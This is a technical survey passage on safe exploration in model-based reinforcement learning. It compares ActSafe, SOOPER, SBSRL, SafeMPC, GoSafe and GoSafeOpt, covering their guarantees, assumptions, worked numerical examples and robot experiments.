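Every method so far relies on a certified set of states. Even SageDynX, which explores by choosing among policies, needs a certified terminal set and must keep solving planning problems while the system moves. For a robot that sees through a camera, each observation has thousands of pixels, which rules out a grid and makes a terminal set very hard to specify.

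Methods for larger systems therefore certify whole policies. Each state and action has a cost c(x,u), and the expected total cost of running a policy π for an episode of T steps under dynamics f is

J_c(π,f) = E[c(x_0,u_0) + … + c(x_{T−1},u_{T−1})].

The learner may run a policy π if J_c(π,f) is at most a limit d under every plausible dynamics model f. Simulating episodes with the learned model gives an estimate of J_c. The amount of computation depends on the number and length of these episodes, so the method needs no grid, and the policy can be a large neural network.

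In exchange, the guarantee is only safety in expectation, which permits occasional failures. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, a robot typically incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard, and a common limit is an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The theorems still include a probability of 1 − δ, but it is the probability that every policy run during learning has an expected cost within the limit. The expectation also assumes a fixed distribution of starting states, so the system must be reset after each episode.

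### ActSafe's pessimistic policy set

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, proved that a learner of this kind can stay within the limit in every episode and still find a near-optimal policy. Their analysis uses a GP for the whole of f. Let M_n be the set of dynamics that fit inside every confidence band so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any of them:

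P_n(π) = max J_c(π,f) over all f in M_n.

The safe set starts as a seed of policies known to respect the limit. After each episode, a new policy π joins if the set already contains some policy π' with

P_n(π') + D(π,π') ≤ d.

D limits the extra cost that can result from the difference between the two policies' actions. If the actions never differ by more than a, D is at most T(L_c a + T C_max L_f a/σ), where L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics and C_max is the highest cost per step. The noise level σ is in the denominator because the more noise there is, the less a small change in the action alters the distribution of the next state.

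These enlargements are tiny. With episodes of 100 steps, σ = 0.1, and all other constants equal to 1, a certified policy whose pessimistic cost is 1 below the limit can be used to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by at most about 0.00001.

In the first stage, the learner ignores reward and runs the certified policy whose trajectory could pass through the most total uncertainty under some plausible model. Like SafeOpt's expanders, this keeps the learner from getting stuck trying what already looks best. After n* episodes, the learner switches to the certified policy with the highest guaranteed reward.

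The theorem assumes a known norm bound, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, continuous policies, Gaussian noise, known reward and cost functions, and at least one safe policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode then respects the limit. The final policy's reward is also within ε of the best that H enlargements could have reached if the dynamics had been known to precision ε. The number of episodes n* has to satisfy

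n*/(β⁴γ) ≥ constant × (H + 1)T⁶/ε²,

where β and γ are the values after n* episodes. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64, and for Safety Gym's 1,000 steps the factor T⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. The theorem proves that exploration ends, but it gives no usable estimate of when.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm is hard to implement. The version they ran accepts any policy whose cost is at most d under every model in the current confidence band. If the band contains the true dynamics, such a policy is safe. Their claim that this simpler set lies inside the analysed one does not follow from the definitions, because a policy unlike any earlier one can pass the simpler test. The safety argument therefore still holds for the version they ran, but the exploration guarantee would need a new proof.

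With GP models, ActSafe learned about a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole in ten episodes each without incurring any cost. The pendulum had to keep its angular velocity below 6 with a cost limit of zero. This limit is as strict as a constraint at every step, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically all of them are zero. OPAX, an exploration method without constraints, and a version of ActSafe that planned with the mean prediction alone both incurred costs, but ended with higher rewards than ActSafe.

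Even these runs only approximated the worst case. The program simulated several trajectories, drawing a new model error at every step, and took the highest cost among them. Independent errors partly cancel, so over 25 steps errors of 0.1 typically add up to about 0.5. They would add up to 2.5 if they always pointed the same way, as they do when the estimate of a pendulum's mass is wrong. The simulated trajectories can therefore miss the true worst case.

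### Ensembles and world models

The computing time for an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which makes it impractical for millions of camera images. For larger tasks, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of world models, which are neural networks trained separately on the same data. Each network compresses observations into a small internal state and predicts how that state will change. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so their spread can replace σ_n.

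No theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the spread of the ensemble's predictions. The networks share data and design, so they can all make the same mistake. If a car has only driven on dry asphalt, every network may predict good grip on ice. Engineers can rescale the spread to match the errors on held-out data, but this corrects it only on average over familiar situations. A certificate needs a band that is valid everywhere the policy might go.

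The practical version of ActSafe adds a penalty λσ_n to the predicted cost at each step and requires the total to stay under the limit. A large enough λ would make the total a true upper bound, but As and colleagues tuned λ by hand. They also did not use a safe seed. A network with random weights cannot be used to identify safe policies, so the robot first collected data for 200,000 steps, or 4% of the training budget, during which violations were not counted. They suggest that on a real system this data could be collected under supervision.

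On three Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe trained a policy with 750,000 parameters that exceeded the cost limit far less than three existing methods (LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and constrained policy optimization). Its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. In harder versions of the tasks, which gave little or no reward until the robot got close to its target, ActSafe's estimated cost, averaged over 50 episodes, exceeded the limit once, in one of the three tasks. The robot may still have entered hazards more than once, since the average can hide individual entries. A greedy version without the exploration stage earned much less reward.

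Safety constraints can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after exploring for one million steps. OPAX failed after one million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. It took longer because it also explored unsafe states.

The largest test was a simulated humanoid crossing a field of poles, with a camera image as input and a ready-made controller for walking. ActSafe violated the constraints much less often than OPAX and earned a comparable reward. The theorem, which requires a valid confidence band and a safe seed, does not cover any of the results with world models.

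### Handing control back to a prior policy

A robot often comes with a policy that is safe but slow, trained in a simulator or from recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy, called the prior, as both the safe seed and the backup. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a second policy explore and checks each action before the robot takes it. The action may go ahead if

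C_t + α^t Q_n(x_t,u_t) < d.

C_t is the cost so far in this episode, and α is a discount factor slightly below 1. Q_n is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy. If the test fails, the agent follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the car has already incurred a cost of 3. If the car takes the next action and the prior then takes over, the model predicts a further cost of 4, plus a margin of 2 for uncertainty. The total is 9, so the car may take the action. If a faster turn would raise the total to 11, the prior takes control instead.

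The safety proof resembles the one for SafeMPC's stored plan. Each successful test already accounts for the cost of switching to the prior one step later, so if the next test fails, the expected cost of switching is within the limit. The explorer can visit states that the prior would never enter, provided the prior's expected cost from those states is low enough.

The prior has to respect the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. Wendl and colleagues also assume that in every state the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong condition, because a prior trained to drive slowly may never have encountered a skid, while the best safe policy might be able to recover from one. The optimality result assumes this condition, but the safety argument works without it because the test checks the prior's predicted cost before each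 action.

SOOPER enlarges the set of safe policies without storing it. As data accumulate, the uncertainty part of Q_n shrinks and the test stops the explorer later or not at all, so more policies can run for a whole episode. These policies form an implicit set, like the implicit safe set in predictive control.

The explorer trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the test fails and the explorer receives the reward that the prior could be guaranteed to earn from that point. Triggering the prior is therefore worthwhile only if the explorer can't do better. This removes the constraint from the training problem, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. In an ablation on the cart-pole and the racing car, a version without this early ending in simulation kept incurring high costs, because its training did not discourage triggering the prior.

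A bonus for uncertainty, added to the reward, makes the explorer learn about the dynamics while it works on the task. ActSafe's guarantee of good performance begins only after its exploration stage, but SOOPER's covers the whole run. The cumulative regret after N episodes is the total reward lost compared with always running the best safe policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that it is at most of the order

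γ^(7/2) √N,

where γ is the information capacity for about N log N measurements. If γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

This condition is demanding for Matérn kernels. Under the usual bound on γ, the smoothness ν must exceed 3d_in, where d_in is the number of inputs. A car with four state variables and two action variables has d_in = 6, so ν must exceed 18, compared with 6 for ActSafe's theorem and 3 for SageDynX's.

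The safety theorem also requires a very large penalty for uncertainty. With α = 0.99, four state variables, β = 7, σ = 0.1 and costs of at most 1, the penalty's weight is about 21,000. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would add a cost of 21 in a single step, and the prior would control the robot almost all the time, so practical values have to be much smaller. The discount factor also weakens the guarantee, because a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a crash at the start.

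### Experiments with policy priors

The tested version of SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks and learns the reward and cost functions along with the dynamics. Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulators with altered physics, then continued learning under the correct physics. Across five simulated tasks, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. On each task, its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within it. SOOPER also succeeded on a cart-pole controlled from 64 × 64 pixel images and on a navigation task with a prior trained on two million recorded transitions.

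One test compared the learned prior with a hand-written backup that brakes. The robot had to reach a target half the size of the one used to train the prior. With the braking backup, it respected the limit but learned more slowly. When the explorer started from scratch instead of from the prior, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. So a good prior also guides exploration.

In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled racing car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little cost. Starting from a prior from a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward over five repetitions, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, it started from a prior trained on 25,000 transitions recorded from the real car and again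 improved on the prior within the limit.

These results are good evidence that the takeover rule works with an ensemble. However, the theorem's guarantee does not yet extend to the neural network version, because nobody has shown that the ensemble's spread contains the true dynamics or that the chosen penalty is large enough. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the researchers disturbed its actions by up to an eighth of their full range, even though the prior had been trained without such disturbances. This suggests that SOOPER can tolerate some modelling errors, at least when the prior is cautious.

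### A finite sample of models

ActSafe's worst case over all plausible models is intractable to compute, and SOOPER's penalty can be far too conservative. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a check on a finite number of models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions from the GP before learning starts and admits a policy only if the policy's expected cost is low enough under all M.

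As in the sampling theorem of Prajapat and colleagues, only one sample has to be close to the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues adapt that theorem to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some sample is within ζ of the truth in every component and at every input if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

As before, φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks, and n_x is the number of state variables. After each episode, the algorithm clips every sample to the current confidence band. If the true dynamics lie inside the band, clipping never moves a sample farther from them, so the close sample stays close.

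The remaining error requires a safety margin. Each sampled cost must be at most d − Δ, where

Δ = ζ √n_x T² C_max/σ.

The learner does not know which sample is close to the true dynamics, but the policy passes under every sample, including that one, and the margin covers the difference between that sample and the true dynamics.

Both formulas quickly become impractical. With δ = 0.05 and B²/2 + φ(ζ) = 5, about 440 samples are enough for one state variable, but four require about 1.5 billion. With four state variables, 100 steps, σ = 0.1 and C_max = 1, a precision of ζ = 0.001 gives a margin of 200, even though the total cost cannot exceed 100. Reducing the margin to 1 requires ζ = 0.000005, which raises the number of samples further.

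SBSRL also explores differently from SOOPER. It maximises reward under the mean model, subject to a minimum total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory. If the most rewarding policy is informative enough to meet this minimum, the learner runs it. When no safe policy meets it, exploration ends. This minimum replaces SOOPER's bonus and is easier to interpret than the bonus's weight, which needs tuning, but Vignola and colleagues still had to tune the minimum in their experiments.

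They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during learning keeps the expected cost within the limit, and exploration ends after on the order of γ³/ε² episodes. The final policy is then within ε of the best among policies that stay far enough below the limit and are connected to the seed by a continuous path of such policies. The seed must contain a policy that meets the limit by a margin under every function in the initial confidence band.

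### Thirty samples, then five networks

In the GP experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples. SBSRL stayed within the limits on the pendulum and the cart-pole throughout learning, while a version that checked only the mean model violated them on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe explored for three episodes or five before optimizing for reward.

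To match ActSafe's procedure, the main runs drew a new error at every step instead of using complete sampled functions, and the theorem does not cover this. A separate comparison tested three kinds of sampling over five runs each. The version closest to the theory, which drew functions once and then clipped them, caused no violations, and neither did the version with independent errors. Drawing new functions after each episode led to a small violation in one run on the cart-pole. The results are encouraging for two small systems, but 30 samples are far fewer than the theorem requires.

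For larger systems, the algorithm replaces the GP samples with five neural networks and checks the predicted cost under each one. Vignola and colleagues state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems". The sampling theorem relies on how GP functions are distributed, and training five networks on the same data gives no comparable assurance that one of them is close to the true dynamics.

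They tested it on the same type of racing car. Because of delays in the sensors and motors, the model also needed recent measurements and actions, making 45 inputs in total. Training began with 25,000 real transitions collected by a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car earned more reward than with its starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that averaged the five cost predictions had higher costs.

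In simulation, SBSRL was run 25 times on each of five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, using five different starting models. It respected the limits in all five tasks and earned more reward than SOOPER. A standard method without safety pessimism violated the limits in some tasks. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough for safety, and adding more increased the safety margin but slightly reduced the reward.

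### Seeds, models and promises compared

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed in the theorem | At least one policy known to be safe | A prior that is safe under all initial models and costs no more than the best safe policy from any state | A policy that is safe with a margin under all initial models |
| Starting point in the largest tests | 200,000 steps in which violations did not count | A prior trained in a simulator or on recorded data | A model and policy trained on recorded data |
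| Model in the theorem | GP | GP or another model with a valid band | Functions sampled from a GP |
| Model in the largest tests | Ensemble of world models | Ensemble of neural networks | Five neural networks |
| Safety promise | Expected cost per episode | Expected discounted cost per episode | Expected cost per episode |
| Performance promise | Near-optimal final policy | Limited total loss during learning | Near-optimal final policy |
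| Largest systems tested | Simulated humanoid with camera input | Real racing car, simulated humanoid | Real racing car with 45 model inputs, simulated humanoid |
| Does the theorem cover the neural network version? | No | No | No |

ActSafe's theorem requires the least at the start, but its neural network version is the least safe early on, since the robot may do damage during the first 200,000 steps. SOOPER suits a robot that already has a cautious controller, and it is the only one of the three that switches to a backup during an episode. SBSRL and ActSafe choose a policy in advance and run it to the end, even if the episode starts to go badly.

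The largest of these test systems are far more complex than the 12-variable quadrotor simulated with a predictive filter. However, the experiments here mostly measure average costs, while the filter's guarantee covers every step.

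## What exploration is given up

All the methods so far leave some safe behaviour unexplored. Some of it would stay unexplored even if the learner had unlimited computing time and exact values for every constant, because the data that could show whether it is safe are too dangerous to collect. The rest is missed because the bounds and grids are coarser than necessary, and better mathematics or a faster computer could recover it.

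### Safe regions with danger in between

Suppose a turbine shaft runs smoothly below 2,000 revolutions per minute and above 3,000, but breaks apart from vibration if it stays between those speeds for long. A learner that starts at 1,000 can extend its certified set to nearly 2,000. The learner would have to pass through the dangerous range to find the second safe one by experiment. The shaft might survive if it accelerated quickly enough, but the learner has no safe way to test this.

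Safe policies can form disconnected groups in the same way, so the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues covers only the group that contains the seed. An engineer can overcome this limit with more prior knowledge, such as a second seed above 3,000 revolutions or a physical model that predicts the resonance. More data from below 2,000 revolutions won't help unless the model already relates the two ranges.

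### A seed that teaches nothing

Sometimes the learner cannot even take the first step outwards. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact test for this in linear systems. Under a fixed policy, the system moves from x to Ax, where A is an unknown n × n matrix. The engineer supplies a flat-sided safety region S and a set U of plausible matrices, described by linear inequalities. The learner picks a starting state, lets the system take one step and observes the result without noise. It may start only from a state in S that every matrix still in U maps to a state in S. Learning is complete when only one matrix is left in U.

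A small example shows how this can fail. Let the state have two components, x₁ and x₂, which must both stay between 1 and 3. The second never changes, while the first moves to

a·x₁ + (3 − a)·x₂,

where a is an unknown number between −1 and 4. From (1, 1), the system moves to (3, 1) whatever a is. This start is therefore safe, but it reveals nothing about a. From (1, 2), the first component would move to 2 if a were 4, but to 7 if a were −1. Every start except (1, 1) leaves the region for some plausible a, so the learner can never try anything else. If a is in fact 4, all starts in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 3) and (1.5, 3) are safe, but no safe experiment can establish this.

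Ahmadi and colleagues detect such cases with linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. Each side of S is an inequality hᵀx ≤ b. A start x is safe if, for every side, the largest value of hᵀAx over all matrices A in U is at most b. Finding this largest value for a given x is a linear program. Its dual is a minimisation problem with the same optimal value, so any candidate that satisfies the dual's constraints gives an upper limit on the original maximum. The computer can therefore search together for x and for dual candidates whose upper limits are at most b. All the conditions are linear in these unknowns, so a single linear program describes all the safe starts exactly. If the engineer assigns a linear penalty to starting states, the program also finds the safe start with the lowest penalty.

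The algorithm repeats these steps until one matrix is left:

1. Find the cheapest safe start.
2. Check whether it is a linear combination of earlier starts. Such a start reveals nothing, because the response of a linear system to a combination of starts is the same combination of its responses.
3. If it is, move it slightly towards a safe state that is not such a combination. If there is no such state, report that safe learning is impossible.
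4. Run the system for one step and discard all matrices that do not fit the result.

If the learner reports that the task is impossible, that result is final, because every safe starting state is a combination of earlier ones and no further safe experiment could rule out another matrix. Longer trajectories would not help either, since the learner could have observed the same steps one at a time.

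If learning is possible, n measurements are enough. A learner that ignores safety also needs n if the true matrix is in the interior of U, so safety adds no measurements in this setting, but it does restrict where they can be taken. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, measures the effect of this restriction in 100 random problems with four state variables. The learner minimized an objective that was lower the farther out it started in a given direction. The total averaged −1.22 for the algorithm and −0.77 for a version that had to fix all its starts in advance. Even if the true matrix had been known, the average could not have been below −3.18. The algorithm therefore recovered some of the loss by using each result to choose the next start.

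In another example, planning in advance was impossible, but the adaptive learner succeeded. Only the start (1, 1) was safe at first. The response from that start ruled out enough matrices to make other starts safe, and a second measurement identified the system.

These results depend heavily on the absence of noise. If the origin is strictly inside S and the entries of A have known limits, safe learning is always possible, because a start close enough to the origin is safe under every plausible matrix. Without noise, the tiny response from such a start reveals as much as a large one. But if the sensor has an error of 0.01, a start 0.001 from the origin reveals almost nothing. Ahmadi and colleagues extended the linear program to bounded noise and disturbances, so it can still find all the safe starts, but the learner can no longer be expected to identify the matrix exactly.

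### The noise floor

A learner can reduce the error from sensor noise by averaging repeated measurements. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the typical error tenfold, but no finite number removes it completely. Disturbances that push the system itself also prevent the learner from precisely reaching the state it wants to measure.

In the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues, the tolerance ε therefore has a lower limit proportional to η̄, the largest possible disturbance.

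The formula for choosing uncertain targets partly explains this limit. The band at the target must be at least ε_d wide to guarantee a measurement where the band is at least ε_c wide. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and η̄ = 0.01, ε_d cannot fall below 0.016 for a 10-step plan, or 0.16 for a 30-step plan, even as ε_c shrinks to zero. Targets with narrower bands may remain unexplored however long the system runs.

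Some remaining error is unavoidable, but the minimum is this high partly because the proof assumes that the disturbance pushes in the worst direction at every step and that the dynamics amplify the resulting deviation as much as the Lipschitz constants allow.

### Losses from loose bounds

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant even slightly can prevent nearly all exploration, as it did in the double-integrator test of safe equilibrium exploration.

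The damage is greatest when the learner applies the constant repeatedly over a plan. Suppose each step adds an error of up to w, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy. After h steps, the error can be as large as

w(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1w | 6.5w | 8.8w |
| 1 | 5w | 10w | 20w |
| 1.2 | 7.4w | 26w | 187w |
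| 1.5 | 13w | 113w | 6,600w |

When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Some of this growth can be real, because an unstable system amplifies small errors. But the bound applies the worst amplification found anywhere to every step and every direction.

The error bound can also miss the benefit of feedback. In the one-dimensional example used for SafeMPC, the system moves from x to 1.2x + u, and the correction u = −0.3x reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.9. A general upper limit on L, the factor by which error can grow at each step, is L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. If we measure the change in a state-action pair by its larger component, L_f is 2.2 and L_π is 0.3, so the limit is 2.86. Over ten steps, this gives an error bound of nearly 20,000w, where w is the most error each step can add, but the true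 bound is 6.5w. Feedback can only increase the limit, even when it stabilises the system, so an engineer has to calculate L for the combined system of dynamics and policy.

### Losses that grow with dimension

Simple shapes also become less accurate in higher dimensions. At each planned step, SafeMPC encloses a box of possible model errors in an ellipsoid. The smallest ellipsoid around a box has 1.6 times the box's volume in two dimensions, 4.9 times in four and 17 times in six. The plan must also keep every state in this extra volume safe.

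Grids avoid this problem but quickly become too large. With 100 cells per axis, the number of cells is:

| State variables | Cells | Time for one pass at a microsecond per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 11.6 days |

A six-dimensional grid with 10 cells per axis has only a million cells, but each is ten times as wide as in a grid with 100 cells per axis. The Lyapunov condition must then hold with ten times the margin at each grid point, so fewer states pass. Limited computing power therefore shrinks the certified set, even with the same data.

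### What SafeMPC gave up

SafeMPC's return plans involve both kinds of approximation. Koller and colleagues tested how much these approximations reduce exploration in two simulated systems, with β set to 2.

A pendulum experiment compared return plans of one to five steps by how much information the learner gained about the unknown part of the dynamics. The learner began with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. In the first test, the pendulum could be placed in any state, and the learner chose the most uncertain state and action from which it could certify a return. It did this 300 times for each plan length.

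With one-step plans, the learner barely left the safe set, and the information gained soon levelled off. Four-step plans let it explore much more widely. Five-step plans did worse because the uncertainty predicted for the final step was too large. Longer plans generally yielded less information at first but overtook shorter ones as the model improved. Koller and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the plan length during learning.

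In the second test, the pendulum ran for 200 steps without resets. Four-step plans again gained the most information, with five-step plans slightly behind. Three-step and four-step plans had gained similar amounts after 50 steps, but by the end the four-step plans had gained much more. Adding a separate performance trajectory increased the information gained at every plan length except one step.

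The cart-pole tests measured more directly what is lost by exploring safely. A cart had to carry an upright pole from position −2 to 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3, without letting the pole hit the floor. The learner started without data, had eight episodes of 50 steps, and updated its model after each episode. Koller and colleagues repeated the experiment six times.

The experiment compared SafeMPC, using two-step return plans, with a chance-constrained controller. This controller plans only the performance trajectory, with no return plan, and requires each predicted state to satisfy the constraints with a chosen probability. The costs are averages over the final episode's rollouts, excluding those that crashed.

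| Steps in performance plan | Failures, chance-constrained | Failures, SafeMPC | Cost, chance-constrained | Cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Safety raised the control cost substantially when the controllers planned only 5 or 10 steps ahead. At 10 steps, SafeMPC's cost was four times the other controller's. At 15 steps, it was only 7% higher, while the other controller still crashed in nearly a fifth of its rollouts.

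Koller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the crashes. Short plans did not cover the later consequences of the controller's actions. When plans were long, the solver apparently often failed to find an acceptable one, and the controller had no fallback.

SafeMPC's score of over 1,000 may mean that the cart hardly moved. The published formula adds up 0.1 times the squared distance to the goal at each step, but the reported scores make sense only without the factor of 0.1. In that case, a cart that stayed at its starting point would score about 1,080.

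The samples are small, probably 48 rollouts per setting (eight episodes with six repetitions), so the failure rates correspond to 42, 5 and 9 crashes. Even if the rollouts were independent, no crashes in 48 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. The cost comparison also favours the controller without a return plan, because its crashes do not count towards its average. With 5-step plans, it completed only about six rollouts across all eight episodes, so its final-episode cost of 282 comes from very few runs. SafeMPC had an advantage too, because Koller and colleagues designed its backup controller from the true dynamics near the upright position.

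Longer return plans helped on the pendulum but not on the cart-pole. On the cart-pole, performance improved fairly steadily from episode to episode with plans of one or two steps, but fluctuated with three or four. Koller and colleagues think the longer plans may have allowed more aggressive manoeuvres, from which the system had to recover. Without a performance trajectory, SafeMPC found no reasonable strategy.

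### Trying uncertified policies with a backup ready

A learner can recover some of the lost exploration if it is allowed to start running a policy before proving it safe. SafeOpt needs the proof first because it treats each trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a robot takes time to fail, so a supervisor can watch its state and intervene before it does.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, used this to reach disconnected groups of safe policies. GoSafe doesn't learn a dynamics model. It fits a GP to the safety margin of a whole run as a function of the controller's settings and the starting state, and works in three stages:

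1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state to explore the settings connected to the seed.
2. Vary the starting state as well, to learn from which states the known controllers can keep the system safe.
3. Try settings outside the certified set. If the state reaches the border of the region covered by stage 2, switch to a backup controller that is safe from there.

If a trial in stage 3 finishes without intervention, GoSafe adds its settings to the certified set and explores around them. If the backup takes over, GoSafe records the attempt and may repeat it later, when it has backups for more states.

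The guarantee is weaker because it no longer covers the policy being tried. GoSafe guarantees only that the whole trial, including any intervention, will be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It finds the best policy overall if that policy's path stays away from the border of the largest region for which GoSafe can learn backups. It would not help with the turbine shaft, because the dangerous states lie between safe ones and the backup would take over before the shaft reached the higher speeds.

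Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two controller settings on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that rotates horizontally. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 in the second stage, GoSafe started trying settings elsewhere. The backup stopped most of these trials early, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe area, where the best controller was slightly better than any in the first. The pole never dropped during several complete runs.

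Expected improvement with constraints, a method that tolerates failures, found a similar controller in 28 and 18 trials in its two runs. But it failed 10 times in one run and 7 times in the other. GoSafe avoided these failures on this machine but needed many more trials.

### Backups collected along the way

GoSafe's second stage needs a grid over states and settings, which limits it to systems with about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes the grid. A controller that completes a safe run is also a safe backup from every state it passed through, because the system's future depends only on its present state and the controller. GoSafeOpt stores these states, so it never has to explore the state space deliberately.

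During a trial of uncertified settings, the algorithm compares each new state x with the stored states. The trial may continue if, for some stored state x_s and its controller,

l ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ).

Here l is a lower bound on that controller's safety margin, L_x limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the system can move before the next measurement. Suppose a stored run kept a robot arm at least 10 cm from a wall, so l is 10 cm, and suppose L_x is 2 and Ξ is 1 cm. The new trial may then continue while the arm is within 4 cm of the stored state. At the first measurement beyond that, the arm is at most 5 cm from the stored state, so the margin is at least 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 cm, which is just enough for the backup to work.

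Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm, tracking the position and velocity of its hand as six state variables. In the first simulated task, SafeOpt could hardly improve on its initial controller because the best one lay in a separate safe region. GoSafeOpt found that region and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive search, inside its tolerance of 0.1. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, 99.9% of its trials were safe. The few failures happened in its SafeOpt stage, not while it was trying uncertified settings. In a second simulated task, GoSafeOpt had no failures, while expected improvement with constraints performed about as well but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

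The real arm had to follow a path near a wall. GoSafeOpt tuned three controller settings in three runs of 50 trials each, and the arm never hit the wall. A version of SafeOpt for larger problems was also safe in all three runs but found a worse controller. For two of the three settings, GoSafeOpt chose the highest value allowed, which was more aggressive than the manufacturer's setting. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had disconnected safe regions, so GoSafeOpt's advantage may have come from jumping ahead within a single region.

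### Is the trial itself too risky?

One objection to these methods is that, during a trial, the learner deliberately runs a controller that nobody has shown to be safe and relies on the backup to take over in time. If Ξ or L_x is too low, the backup may take over too late.

If the assumptions hold, trying an uncertified policy is no more dangerous than running a certified one, because the proof covers a backup taking over. Whenever a measurement lets the trial continue, some backup is guaranteed to work until the next measurement. SafeOpt also relies on constants that engineers can't verify, such as the norm bound, and the simulated arm's failures all came from the SafeOpt stage.

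This answers the objection in principle, but GoSafeOpt adds assumptions that matter most during the uncertified trials. It needs a safe seed, a norm bound and Lipschitz constants. It also needs Ξ, its bound on movement between measurements, to hold for every possible action. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest estimating Ξ with a simulator, a physical model or controlled experiments using the initial safe controller. But experiments with a gentle controller provide little evidence of how far an aggressive one can move the arm between measurements. A physical limit on the motors' speed would be better evidence.

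The method can handle a safety constraint that depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall, but not a limit on a total added up over the run, because the trial and the backup could each stay below that limit and still exceed it together. The algorithm also resets the arm to a known starting state after each trial, so it does not suit a system that has to learn on one continuous trajectory.

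### What recent comparisons measure

Safe learners can skip some of their exploration without accepting more risk. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), the goal-directed method GoOSE outperformed SafeOpt and one other method, both of which enlarge the safe set for its own sake. The difference was greater in two dimensions than in one, because a two-dimensional safe set has more boundary that is irrelevant to the task.

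Recent benchmarks also suggest that safety and reward conflict less than one might expect. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy on recorded data, then uses GPs to search over just two numbers, a reward target and a safety target. With a cost limit of 20, its method was the only one tested that met the limit in every task, and it earned the highest reward in most of them. Searching over two numbers avoids the usual growth in difficulty with dimension, but the policy sometimes still had trouble staying safe after its first deployment.

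*SHAPO* (2026) plots reward against the rate of safety costs during training for several existing algorithms, with and without a change to how they update the policy. The change improved safety, reward or both on all four tasks. For one algorithm, the paper also varies the initial weight of the safety penalty, and the change improved the trade-off at every setting. At least part of the reward that algorithm seemed to give up for safety was therefore lost because of how it trained the policy.

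These benchmarks measure average costs over many runs. A proof that covers every step may cost the learner much more reward.
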